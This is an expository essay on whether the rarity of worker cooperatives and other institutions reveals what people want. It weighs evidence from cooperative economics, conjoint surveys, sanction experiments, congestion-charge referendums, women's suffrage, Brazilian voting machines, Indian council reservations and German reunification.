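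People willing to go to this trouble may also be unusual. Elster quotes the economist Louis Putterman's suggestion that experiments in reform attract unstable people and excessive risk-takers. Elster compares this to Tocqueville's remark that marriages for love in aristocratic societies tended to be unhappy, because it took stubbornness to defy convention and two stubborn people are unlikely to get on. Early cooperatives might fail for a similar reason, and their failure would be poor evidence of how cooperatives would do if ordinary people joined them.

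These barriers considerably weaken the argument from rarity. American worker cooperatives have only 2,380 jobs, so hardly any American has ever turned down a job in one. But the barriers don't fully explain the rarity, because workers could avoid most of them by buying an existing firm. The firm's own assets could serve as collateral, the riskiest years would be over, and the sale price could reward the founder. American law also gives owners generous tax incentives to sell to their employees. Yet American workers have created almost all of their cooperatives from scratch, and Olsen says he can't explain why.

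Employee share ownership plans make the rarity of worker-run firms more puzzling. Under these plans, a trust holds shares for the workers. In thousands of American companies, which together have over a million workers, the trust holds most or all of the shares. These companies have financed worker ownership on a large scale, but they rarely let the workers control the firm. The owner generally decides whether to sell and on what terms, and managers have good reasons to prefer a plan that leaves them in charge. If the workers were never offered control, their acceptance of ownership without it doesn't show how much they value control, or that they care only about the money.

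### Cooperatives that turn into ordinary firms

Some successful cooperatives stop being cooperatives because their members earn more by hiring workers than by admitting new members. Suppose ten members share an income of $600,000, or $60,000 each, and an eleventh worker would add $50,000. If they admit her as a member, everyone's share falls to about $59,100. If they hire her for a wage of $40,000, each member's share rises to $61,000. The members face the same incentive every time the firm grows, and after enough hiring it becomes a conventional firm with the members as employers.

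Elster found many examples in a history of British cooperatives from 1894. In Northamptonshire, the members of a boot and shoe cooperative would not admit every worker who wanted to join. The excluded workers founded two cooperatives of their own. These also began to turn people away, and those people founded more. At a cotton mill in Rochdale, which shared its profits with its workers, success attracted outside investors. The number of shareholders grew from two or three hundred to 1,400, and the newcomers abolished the workers' bonus.

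Elster blames such changes partly on the surrounding economy. Cooperatives can hire wage workers and sell shares only because other firms have created markets for labour and capital, and he thinks people may harm their own long-term interests by doing so. The surrounding capitalist economy may also cost cooperatives money. If a cooperative teaches its members how to run a business and some then leave for other firms, those firms benefit from the training without paying for it. Elster thinks this effect could be important, but calls it speculative.

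In the Northamptonshire case, excluded workers wanted a share in running a firm enough to start their own, more than once. But members who already had a share preferred a larger bonus to having more colleagues with an equal vote. They wanted to avoid having a boss themselves, which is different from wanting nobody to have one. A count of cooperatives would not distinguish these aims, so cooperatives could be common even if there were little support for equality at work.

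### The case that cooperatives are less efficient

A simpler explanation is that cooperatives are rare because they waste money and so can't pay workers enough to make up for the risk. Workers might like a vote and still prefer higher wages. William Nuttall, who took part in the British debate about cooperatives, wrote in 1877 that working men preferred to work where the wages and conditions were best and to invest where they would earn most, which need not be the same place.

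Economists have found several reasons to expect waste in worker-run firms, one of which concerns investment. Suppose a machine would cost each member $1,000 and bring in $200 a year for ten years. A member who plans to retire in four years would get back only $800, so she would vote against it. A shareholder with the same plans would vote in favour, because she could sell her shares at a price that reflected the later profits. Bowles and Gintis (1993) credit Jensen and Meckling, among others, with showing that cooperatives will invest too little if members lose their claim on the firm's capital when they leave. But Bowles and Gintis object that such studies compare real problems in cooperatives with capitalist firms in an imaginary world of perfect markets. Some cooperatives, including the best-known group, Mondragon in Spain, avoid the problem by continuing to pay members after they retire.

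Members may also vote to share income in a way that discourages effort. In Kremer (1997), *Why are Worker Cooperatives So Rare?*, workers invest in a firm before they know how able they will be, then vote on how pay should depend on output. Suppose that five members would produce $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $100,000 if each kept their own output. Under equal pay, everyone works a little less and total output falls by a tenth, from $250,000 to $225,000, so each member gets $45,000. Three of the five would otherwise earn less, so equal pay wins the vote. In a firm with outside owners, the two most productive workers would leave. In the cooperative they may stay, because leaving means losing the return on their investment.

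Kremer thinks this can explain why cooperatives typically have egalitarian pay. If he is right, equal pay is poor evidence of an egalitarian aim, because the members who vote for it in his model do so only to raise their own pay.

An economy made up of cooperatives might have a further problem, as the example of the eleventh worker shows. Suppose she would earn only $40,000 elsewhere. Total output would rise by $10,000 if she joined, but the members are better off keeping her out. Caselli and Brzustowski (2021), in *Economic Growth in a Cooperative Economy*, built a model in which cooperatives stay too small for this kind of reason. With numbers chosen to match the American economy, the model's output settled at 73% of its level under capitalism. They call the result illustrative. If it were even roughly right, few workers would accept the loss of income in return for a vote.

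The evidence from existing cooperatives is much more favourable to them. Olsen compares studies of how long they last in several countries. In Uruguay, 38% of cooperatives were still operating after twelve years, compared with 29% of ordinary firms. In France, about three-quarters of one group of cooperatives survived for three years, compared with fewer than 60% of ordinary firms. But half of the British cooperatives founded in 1982 and 1983 had closed within three years, a year sooner than ordinary British firms in an earlier study. Israeli cooperatives also did badly in the long run, perhaps partly because many turned into ordinary firms. Overall, cooperatives seem to last at least as long as other firms. Surveys of the research on productivity also find them no less productive, and possibly slightly more.

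These results matter because the number of firms of any kind depends on how many people start and how long they last. In a steady state,

number of firms = firms founded per year × average lifetime.

If cooperatives last as long as other firms but make up less than 1% of the total, they must also make up less than 1% of new firms. Olsen concludes that we should look for obstacles to founding cooperatives and discount explanations based on inefficiency.

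Studies that find existing cooperatives more productive than ordinary firms do not rule out inefficiency as the reason cooperatives are rare. Caselli and Brzustowski acknowledge that few of the results favourable to cooperatives are free of selection problems. Suppose cooperatives would be 5% more productive than ordinary firms in three industries out of a hundred and 20% less productive in the other 97. If workers set them up only in those three, every study of existing cooperatives would find them more productive, yet cooperatives would be rare because they would be less productive in most industries.

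Survival is also an imperfect measure of efficiency. When prices fall, cooperatives tend to cut pay, whereas ordinary firms cut hours. Members may also keep a firm going out of commitment when an ordinary owner would close it. The Wolverhampton lockmakers survived unfair competition but failed when demand for their best locks collapsed. An ordinary employer would probably have dismissed some of them, but until the money ran out they kept making locks that nobody bought. Long survival is therefore better evidence that members want to keep their cooperatives than that cooperatives are efficient.

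Still, the evidence rules out the crudest version of the argument, that cooperatives are so badly run that no sensible person would join one. It does not show whether they could match ordinary firms in steel or software, where few have tried.

### Wants that depend on what exists

The rarity of cooperatives might also cause workers not to want them. Elster thinks people tend to see the way their economy is organised as better than the alternatives, a process he calls adaptive preference formation. Someone who has always had a boss may put little value on taking part in decisions. The argument from rarity would then reach a true conclusion, that workers don't want cooperatives, but would no longer show that having more cooperatives would make workers worse off.

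Elster separates a worker's wish to join a cooperative from her wish to live in an economy made up of them, and either could depend on what she is used to. He also asks what the preference adapts to. Workers in a socialist country might prefer socialism only while the law bans capitalist firms. A preference that survived legalization would be more robust. The same test could apply to workers who prefer ordinary firms, but Elster has no data on how their preferences form. Without such data, almost any lack of demand could be explained away as adaptation.

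He also considers workers who want a cooperative economy but won't take the first step. Suppose that 70% of workers would prefer one, that 30% would prefer capitalism, and that isolated cooperatives do badly for the reasons already given. If cooperatives would flourish once 70% of workers were in them, the government could subsidise them for a while and then stop. If members would keep returning to ordinary firms, the majority would need a permanent ban on those firms, which would also bind the 30% who prefer capitalism. We can't tell which of these situations we are in from where people work now.

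Elster concludes that we don't know whether cooperatives are rare because they are inferior or because of the economy around them. He argues that since the basic case for them is one of justice, governments should promote them unless someone shows they are inherently inefficient. He compares this to extending the vote, which nobody could prove would lead to better decisions. His argument for promoting cooperatives assumes that justice favours them, not that workers want them. Someone who thinks justice is neutral here could use the same ignorance as a reason for governments not to intervene.

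### What workers say about having a voice

Because jobs in cooperatives are so scarce, researchers have asked workers what they want. *Worker Voice in America* (Kochan, Yang and colleagues, 2019) compared how much influence American workers have on their jobs with how much they think they should have, and called the difference a voice gap. According to MIT Sloan, a majority had less say than they thought they should on pay, benefits, job security, promotions and respect. Nearly half of non-union workers said they would vote for a union, compared with about a third in surveys from the 1970s and 1995. *The Worker Voice Gap* (Hertel-Fernandez and Kochan, 2026) also concludes that influence over decisions is an important part of a good job.

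Asking workers how much say they ought to have doesn't show what they would give up for it, so their answers are closer to a measure of what they think they are due than of demand. Workers who want more say also may not want a cooperative, since a union, a better manager or a works council might satisfy them. Kochan and colleagues found that no single way of giving workers a voice suited every worker or every issue.

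Researchers have used conjoint experiments to find out which arrangements workers prefer. Each respondent sees descriptions of two imaginary options side by side and picks one. A computer sets every feature at random, so a high salary is no more likely to appear with one form of ownership than with another. If respondents pick 55% of the firms with workers on the board and 48% of those without, putting workers on the board raises a firm's chance of being picked by 7 percentage points on average. A conjoint experiment can include features that no employer offers, whereas the forecasters who used BART's attributes could learn only about features that already varied in people's lives.

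In 2018, Hertel-Fernandez, Kimball and Kochan surveyed 4,203 employed Americans below executive level for *What Forms of Representation do American Workers Want?* Each respondent saw four pairs of imaginary labour organisations, which differed in nine ways, and said which they would join and how much they would pay in dues. Health insurance and pensions that workers could keep between jobs raised the chance of joining by over 16 percentage points, and negotiating with employers over pay and conditions raised it by more than 12. Giving workers a formal or informal role in top management's decisions, including seats on the board, added only 3 or 4 points.

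This partly supports the view that workers care more about material benefits than control. But respondents were choosing an organisation to represent them, and a representative on the board gives workers much less control than running the firm would. The choices also included arrangements that American law doesn't currently support, so workers could not have revealed a preference for them by joining a union.

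### Choosing between imaginary employers

In 2020, the political scientists Soumyajit Mazumder and Alan Yan asked 1,002 Americans about workplaces directly, showing them four pairs of job offers from imaginary firms. The firms differed in 18 ways, including pay, hours, health insurance and who owned or controlled them. The table compares firms that gave workers some ownership or control with firms privately owned by shareholders who did not work there.

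| Feature of the firm | Change in the chance of choosing it | Change in the chance of expecting more responsibilities there | Estimated equivalent in annual salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers sit on the board | +7 points | +4 points | $70,000 |
| Workers are shareholders | +10 points | +3 points | $100,000 |
| Workers elect their managers | +5 points | +2 points | $40,000 |

Because pay and benefits varied independently, respondents had less reason to choose a democratic firm just because they assumed it would pay better. They also thought workers would have more power in such firms, and the researchers' analysis suggests that this explains most of the appeal of board seats and elected managers. The researchers conclude that workers' preferences can't explain why democratic firms are so rare.

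The salary figures are too large to believe. If 7 points are worth $70,000, then an extra $10,000 a year changes only about one choice in a hundred, and real job-seekers surely care more about money than that. Respondents had 18 features to read and probably paid too little attention to pay. Mazumder and Yan treat the amounts as upper limits. Part of the effect may also be a dislike of private owners, because the comparison was with privately owned firms, and respondents preferred publicly traded firms to those as well. The evidence that they preferred board seats or worker shareholding even to publicly traded firms was fairly weak.

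An average can also be positive because a minority feels strongly. If board seats raised the chance of choosing a firm by 50 points for a fifth of respondents and lowered it by 4 points for everyone else, the average effect would be about +7 points, even though most respondents disliked the feature. Mazumder and Yan looked for this pattern in their results and found little sign of it, though Republicans were less keen than Democrats on putting workers on the board.

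In 2022, they described the same three arrangements to another 2,105 Americans and told some of them that workers would have more work and responsibility. This reduced support by only 3 points, and majorities still favoured all three. But these were the only drawbacks they mentioned. Members of a real cooperative may also have to invest their savings, which they could lose along with their jobs, and perhaps accept lower pay. None of the respondents had to consider these drawbacks or take the job they picked, and people often overstate what they would give up when they don't have to give it up.

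The two experiments therefore give fairly good evidence that many American workers would like more say if everything else stayed the same. They are much weaker evidence that those workers would accept the terms a cooperative could offer. Suppose results like these had a 90% chance of appearing if workers wanted cooperatives on those terms, and a 50% chance if they didn't. Someone who thought barriers had an 80% chance of keeping cooperatives rare even if workers wanted them, and so started with a 47% probability that workers did, should raise it to about 62%. Someone who thought cooperatives were easy to found, and so started at 10%, should move only to 17%. The two interpret the results in the same way but still disagree because they have different beliefs about lenders, founders and the cost of a machine.

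## What people chose once the option existed

The Americans in Mazumder and Yan's study chose jobs at imaginary firms, so they never had to work there. Researchers can learn more by giving people a real option to choose an institution and recording what they do. They can do this at any time in a laboratory, but elsewhere they have to wait for a government to introduce a road toll or change an electoral law.

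### Moving to a community with sanctions

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let people move freely between two communities, one where members could punish each other and one where they couldn't. The 84 participants played in seven groups of 12 for 30 rounds. In each round, everyone chose a community, received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into that community's common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the community's members. In a community of 12, people got back only 0.13 tokens for each token they put in, so they faced the isolation paradox.

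Everyone then received another 20 tokens. In the community without sanctions, members kept them. In the other, members saw what each person had contributed and could spend tokens on rewards or punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three from the person punished. Participants could see the average earnings in both communities before choosing a community again.

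The share of people choosing the community with sanctions rose from 37% in the first round to 93% in the last. By then, that community's members were contributing 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earning 51.4 a round, while the few people in the other community contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9. A vote before the first round would probably have rejected an institution that almost everyone later joined. In an abstract quoted by Giberson (2006), the experimenters wrote that the population moved "despite initial aversion".

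Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories, using the original software and translations of the original instructions (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023).

| Laboratory | Chose sanctions in the first round | Chose sanctions in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 37% | 93% |
| Bologna | 59% | 81% |
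| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% |

In the original experiment, experience reversed participants' initial rejection of the community with sanctions. In the replication, more than half of the participants in every laboratory chose that community from the start, and experience raised the overall share from 58% to 85%.

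Before collecting data, the researchers set three criteria for a successful replication: a large majority had to choose sanctions in the last round, and contributions and earnings both had to be significantly higher with sanctions than without. Five laboratories met all three. In Oxford and Warsaw the difference in earnings was too uncertain, and in Oxford the majority was also too small.

The published averages suggest why sanctions raised earnings so little in Oxford. If members contribute c tokens on average, they earn 40 + 0.6c before any punishment. Oxford's members contributed 14.4 tokens on average, so they should have earned 48.6, but they earned only 42.6. Rewards only move tokens between members, so punishment must have used up about six tokens per person. The same calculation gives about five in Warsaw and fewer than two in each of the other laboratories. In Oxford, members of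 the community with sanctions earned only 1.3 tokens more than those in the community without them, and a third of the participants stayed out of the community with sanctions.

Participants could see which community earned more, so their moves are weak evidence about why they wanted sanctions. Someone who thought everyone should contribute equally would have moved, but so would someone who wanted only to earn as much as possible. Both would also have had reason to leave if punishment became too expensive.

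The available options affect what people choose here too. Rockenbach and Wolff (2016), in *Designing Institutions for Social Dilemmas*, asked 24 economics students to write rules for a similar game and revise them over several weeks. The students worked in groups of four, and their grades depended partly on how much other students earned under their rules. Of the 24 sets of rules, only two let players decide who should lose points. Most of the others that took points from players did so automatically, often from whoever had contributed least. All of the first sets of rules used punishment or redistribution, but only half of the last ones did.

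This was a small exploratory study, and the experimenters charged the designers for each rule, which may have influenced what they chose. It still shows how a choice between only two options can mislead. The 93% in the original experiment preferred punishing each other to having no sanctions, but they might have preferred automatic penalties to both, and they weren't offered that option.

### Voting on a rule before living under it

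Participants in these experiments could try a community for one round and leave. A law binds everyone at once, so people usually have to vote on it before living under it, and have to predict how it will change other people's behaviour.

*The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2018) tested whether people can do this in nearly the simplest possible case. Students at Berkeley and Brown played a game in pairs, each choosing whether to cooperate or defect. They could then vote on a tax that took one point from anyone who cooperated and four from anyone who defected.

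| What the players do | Points without the tax | Points with the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 each | 8 each |
| One cooperates and the other defects | 3 for the cooperator, 11 for the defector | 2 for the cooperator, 7 for the defector |
| Both defect | 5 each | 1 each |

The tax lowers every number in the table, but players should do better with it. Without the tax, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 5. With the tax, each earns more by cooperating, so both get 8. Real players came fairly close to these predictions. When the experimenters introduced the tax without a vote, 92% of choices were cooperative, compared with 16% in groups that continued without it.

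Even so, 53.6% of the 528 voters chose the game without the tax. Many had underestimated how much the tax would change other people's behaviour. On average, voters who began without the tax expected it to raise cooperation by 35 percentage points, but the true effect was 76 points.

This error was large enough to change a sensible person's vote. Let q be the chance that the other player cooperates without the tax, and q′ the chance with it. A player who always makes her own best move expects 5 + 6q points without the tax and 2 + 6q′ with it. She should therefore vote for the tax only if

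q′ − q > ½.

Someone who expected a difference of 35 points was right to reject the tax, given what she believed.

To test whether beliefs like these caused the votes, Dal Bó and colleagues gave another 192 students, all voting on the same tax, true information about earlier groups. Some saw results from groups that had cooperated equally often with and without the tax, and 76% of them voted against it. Others saw cooperation rates of 17% without the tax and 83% with it, and about 42% voted against it.

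Experience reduced opposition to the tax, though not everyone learned from it. When one set of participants voted before each of five rounds, the share opposed fell from 51% to 28%. Most of those still opposed at the last vote had played both games, and most of that group had seen a difference in cooperation large enough to make the tax worth supporting.

A first vote can therefore be misleading. Voters tend to undervalue a reform if its costs are immediate but its benefits depend on other people changing what they do, and to overvalue it if its benefits are immediate but other people's responses later undo them. Half of the participants who started with the tax and could vote to abolish it did so. Voters could make either error about the inheritance proposal, depending on whether they thought mainly about the tax or the $50,000 grant.

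The design of a reform can also change its support without changing its purpose. In *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* (Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti, 2026), people chose between an inefficient status quo and one of several reforms that would have improved their total welfare. A tax somewhat like the one above won 27.5% of the vote. Support rose to 41.7% when the tax was combined with incentives meant to appeal even to voters who expected nobody else to change their behavior, and a reform built entirely on such incentives won 70%. Someone who saw only the first vote might have thought that most people didn't want the problem solved.

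### Road charges before and after they began

Stockholm tried a congestion charge before its residents voted on it. From January to July 2006, the city charged drivers roughly €1 to €2, depending on the hour, each time they entered or left the centre on a weekday. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%. The trial ended on 31 July, and residents voted in September on whether to bring the charge back. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) reports the support at each stage.

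| Time | Support for permanent charges |
|---|---|
| Spring 2004 | 43% |
| Just before the trial | 34% |
| During the trial | 53% |
| Referendum, September 2006 | 53% |
| December 2007, after the charge returned | 65% |
| Late 2013 | 72% |

These are good measurements of changing support because pollsters asked similar questions at each stage. People's memories would have been much less reliable. With undecided voters included, support rose from 30% in 2005 to 49% in 2006, but in a 2007 poll only 13% of voters said they had become more positive during 2006. An analyst who relied on those recollections would have concluded that much of the later support had been there all along.

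Personal savings in time or money can't fully explain the change. Support fell before the trial and rose afterwards among people who often paid the charge, people who seldom paid it and people without a car. Among those who paid most often, it rose from 15% to 53% by 2011. Eliasson suggests that support may have risen because the benefits were larger and the disadvantages smaller than most people had expected. People may also have become used to paying for road space, or have resisted a change and defended it once it was in place.

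The last explanation fits the referendum poorly, because the charge was no longer in force and voters who wanted to leave things as they were could have voted no. It may explain more of the later rise, but by then the policy had also changed. A new government had promised to spend the revenue on a motorway around the city, and every major party had accepted the charge. The 72% in 2013 supported a different package from the one 34% had supported before the trial.

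Edinburgh voted on a proposed congestion charge without trying it first, and a clear majority rejected it, according to *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* by the campaign group Transport & Environment. The group credits Stockholm's trial for the yes vote there. The cities differ in other ways too, but Stockholm's own polls support this explanation, since the charge would probably have lost a vote held just before the trial.

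Experience with a policy does not always produce lasting majority support for it. Gothenburg introduced a congestion charge similar to Stockholm's in 2013, and a year later opinion was still evenly divided, according to KTH's *Cities open up to traffic congestion charging*. Maria Börjesson, a transport researcher, thought this was partly because Gothenburg had less congestion to relieve. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support in both cities rose after the charges began but declined slightly after the systems were revised. That decline would be harder to explain if people simply came to like whatever they had.

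New York began charging most cars $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan at peak times in January 2025. In a Siena College poll the month before, 29% of voters across the state supported the plan and 51% opposed it. In March, 33% wanted to keep the charge and 40% wanted to end it. The March poll asked about keeping an existing charge, and it came after President Trump had called for abolishing it, so the two polls are not perfectly comparable. Opposition seems to have fallen, but New Yorkers had lived with the charge for only two months, much less time than Stockholm's residents had before their vote.

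These cases show how support for an institution can change once people have lived with it, but they do not test egalitarian aims. Eliasson cites a survey in Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon that found little or no relation between supporting road charges and wanting more done to reduce differences between rich and poor. We need to study reforms that gave more power to people whose demands politics had neglected if we want to learn about those people.

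### Votes that began to count

American states gave women the vote at different times before a constitutional amendment extended it nationally in 1920. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller 2008) uses these dates. If women had wanted public spending that male voters neglected, a state's policies should have changed soon after women could vote, while policies in states where women could not yet vote should have stayed much the same.

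Miller found that local spending on public health rose by about 35% after women gained the vote. Scientists had recently learned how bacteria spread disease, and cities used the money for door-to-door campaigns that taught families about hygiene. Child mortality fell by 8% to 15%, which would amount to about 20,000 fewer deaths a year across the country. The decline was in deaths from infectious diseases that better hygiene could prevent.

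States gave women the vote at different times, so a national trend, such as advances in medicine, is unlikely to explain the results. Spending jumped soon after the laws changed, which fits an effect of suffrage better than the more worrying possibility that states gave women the vote because they were already gradually becoming more concerned about social problems. A general rise in living standards also fits the results less well, because it should have reduced deaths from causes that did not show the same decline.

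These results show what politicians did when they had to guess what women wanted. In 1921, Congress began to fund health care for mothers and infants, partly because its members feared that women would vote as a bloc against anyone who opposed the funding. By 1929 it was clear that women did not vote as a bloc, and Congress let the programme lapse. The early rise in spending may therefore overstate how strongly women would vote for it, although politicians were still responding to a request from women's organisations.

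Until the late 1990s, Brazilians voting for state legislatures had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot. This was difficult for people who read poorly, and officials discarded a large share of the ballots as blank or invalid. An electronic machine then let voters enter a number, see a photograph of the candidate and confirm their choice. In *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, the economist Thomas Fujiwara (2015) studied what happened when votes that would once have been discarded began to count.

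The government had too few voting machines for the 1998 election, so it used them only in municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters. Municipalities just above this cutoff should have been very similar to those just below it. Fujiwara found that the machines increased the share of ballots with a valid vote by more than 10 percentage points, mainly where residents had little education. He found no such jump at the cutoff in 1994, when everyone used paper, or in 2002, when everyone used a machine.

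He then examined health spending, which mattered most to poorer Brazilians because they relied on public care. State governments set these budgets, so he compared states. Suppose 70% of one state's voters lived in large municipalities and 30% of another's did. The first state would get most of its newly counted votes in 1998, and the second in 2002. If these votes increased health spending, it should have risen earlier in the first state than in the second.

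Spending followed this pattern, and Fujiwara estimated that the machines increased the states' health spending by about a third. Mothers with little education saw a doctor more often during pregnancy and had fewer underweight babies, while he found no similar improvement for more educated mothers. These effects appeared in one group of states and then in the other, which a national trend or a lasting difference between the groups would not easily explain.

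Anyone who used Brazilian state budgets before 1998 to infer demand would have underestimated how much poor people wanted public health care. The study shows that a record of choices can omit poor people's claims even when they have the legal right to make them. Poor people may only have wanted better care for themselves, so the study doesn't show that they held egalitarian aims.

### Women at the head of village councils

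India's reserved council seats provide a cleaner test because officials chose the villages at random. A 1993 constitutional amendment reserved a third of village council seats and a third of council head posts for women. Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo studied 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan in *Women as Policy Makers* (2004). The villages required to have a woman as council head were otherwise similar on average to the rest, so later differences in spending were probably due to the reservation.

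The researchers also had evidence of what residents wanted, because they recorded the requests and complaints that men and women brought to the councils. Women in both states asked about drinking water more often than men did. Women raised roads more often than men in West Bengal, but less often in Rajasthan.

Councils led by women spent more on what local women had asked for. In West Bengal, villages with a reserved post had about nine more new or repaired drinking-water sources on average than other villages, and their roads were in better condition. In Rajasthan, villages with a reserved post had between two and three more water sources, but their roads were worse. This pattern is easier to explain if women leaders were responding to what women in each place wanted, or wanted the same things themselves, than if they simply had a different style of government.

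Women could already vote and stand for office, but ordinary voting had not given their requests the same weight. The reservation introduced a new arrangement in each affected village, where people now had to choose a woman to lead the council. They could not refuse one, so the election of a woman was no evidence that they wanted female leaders.

The reservation also encouraged women to speak up. In West Bengal, women were about twice as likely to have taken a request to the head of the council if the post was reserved for a woman. The increase could mean that women already had these complaints but expected a male leader to ignore them, or that having a woman in charge led them to want things they had not previously thought of asking for.

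### Whether the institution creates the demand

This ambiguity is the main objection to using people's choices under a new institution as evidence of what they wanted before it existed. A preference is endogenous if the institution meant to satisfy it created or changed it. If women asked for more because the reservation changed what they wanted, their later requests would not show earlier demands that had gone unrecorded.

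Germany offers the best-known evidence that institutions can have this effect. After the Second World War, the country split into a communist east and a capitalist west, which reunited in 1990. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state should be responsible for people's financial security when they were unemployed, sick or old. East Germans were more likely to say yes, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as income. The gap was larger among older people, who had lived longer under communism.

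East and West Germans were also becoming more alike, and the researchers estimated that the gap between them would close in one to two generations. About a third of the convergence came from older people dying and younger ones growing up, and the rest from people changing their minds. This pattern suggests that living under communism had strengthened support for the state, and that this support weakened after the system ended.

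Part of the gap may be older than communism. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann (2020) showed that before the war, the area that became East Germany already had a larger working class and more communist voters. About a fifth of East Germany's people then left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who most disliked the new system may have been the most likely to leave. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln's comparison therefore relies on a version of the assumption that the two regions began with the same distribution of preferences. These differences make the size of any effect of communism less certain, though they don't rule one out.

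There is also no reason to think that only communism changes what people want. West Germans had spent the same decades in a market economy, which may have reduced their support for state provision. An analyst who discounts East Germans' answers because of where they grew up should discount West Germans' answers too. If people showed no demand for an institution before it was introduced, the objection therefore doesn't justify treating that as their true preference, because the old institutions may have shaped it too.

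Suppose that 60% of people support a reform five years after it began, and that support is measured privately so nobody is afraid to answer. The table shows three ways that level of support could have come about, to illustrate what could distinguish existing demands from new ones.

| What happened | Before the reform | After one year | After five years | Long after repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People already wanted it but couldn't get it | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
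| People misjudged how it would work, then learned | 20% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| People gradually came to want it by living with it | 20% | 28% | 60% | 20% |

A survey after five years would find the same support in all three cases. Earlier polls would identify the first case, and either the speed of the change or people's views after repeal could separate the second from the third. Actual data will rarely separate the cases this clearly, because real populations are usually a mixture of the three, and people can forget what they learned or keep a new taste for decades.

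In the second case, the reform changed people's beliefs, but they may have wanted its results all along. In the tax game, for example, the points had the same value throughout, so voters who switched to the tax after seeing others cooperate had probably learned how to get more of something they already wanted. The same explanation fits many of the people who moved to the community with sanctions. The sanctions became profitable within about five rounds in most of the laboratories, which left little time for anyone to develop new preferences.

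Requests recorded before an option existed are good evidence that a demand was already there, but a lack of requests proves little when people are afraid to speak or expect to lose. American women's clubs campaigned for children's health and for pensions for poor mothers before most women could vote. Their campaigns make it unlikely that suffrage created the demands behind Miller's results, although the campaigners were not typical of all women. In Brazil, the newly counted voters had already been going to the polls, and a machine that recorded their choices more accurately probably didn't give them a new desire for health care, though their spoiled ballots don't show what they had wanted.

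In India, the researchers recorded requests when some council head posts were already reserved for women, so the requests did not strictly come before the reservations. But they also had requests from villages where the post was not reserved, and because villages were chosen at random, those are a good substitute for earlier requests. No reservation had put a woman in charge of these villages' own councils, so that could not be why women there started asking for water.

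Evidence from repeal is much rarer. No American state took the vote away from women in the years Miller studied, and Brazil did not return to paper ballots. Stockholm switched off its congestion charge for about a year, and a majority voted to bring it back in the second month of that gap. This suggests that support did not depend on the charge being in force, but the gap was too short to show whether people had learned something lasting or formed a habit that would have faded. East Germany has the longest record after an institution ended, and the slow convergence of its people's views with those in the west is the strongest sign among these cases that an institution had changed what people wanted.

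Staggered introduction helps show that the institution caused the change, but can't by itself show how. States that adopted women's suffrage earlier would have changed earlier whether suffrage revealed women's demands or created them. The speed of the response is more informative. American health spending rose almost immediately after suffrage, which is easier to explain if politicians were responding to existing demands. Brazilian spending changed within a few years of each election. Slow cultural change is therefore not the most likely explanation, but there was still enough time for learning to have played a part.

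Because India's reserved posts rotated between villages, researchers could also test whether people's views changed. *Powerful Women* (Beaman et al., 2009) found that the institution increased demand for female leaders: after two elections in which the head of a council had to be a woman, more women stood for and won seats when the post was open to everyone. The researchers also had villagers judge the same speech or description of a leader, presented as either a man's or a woman's. Men who had never had a female council head rated the woman as less effective. Those who had already had one did not, but they still said they would rather have a man in charge.
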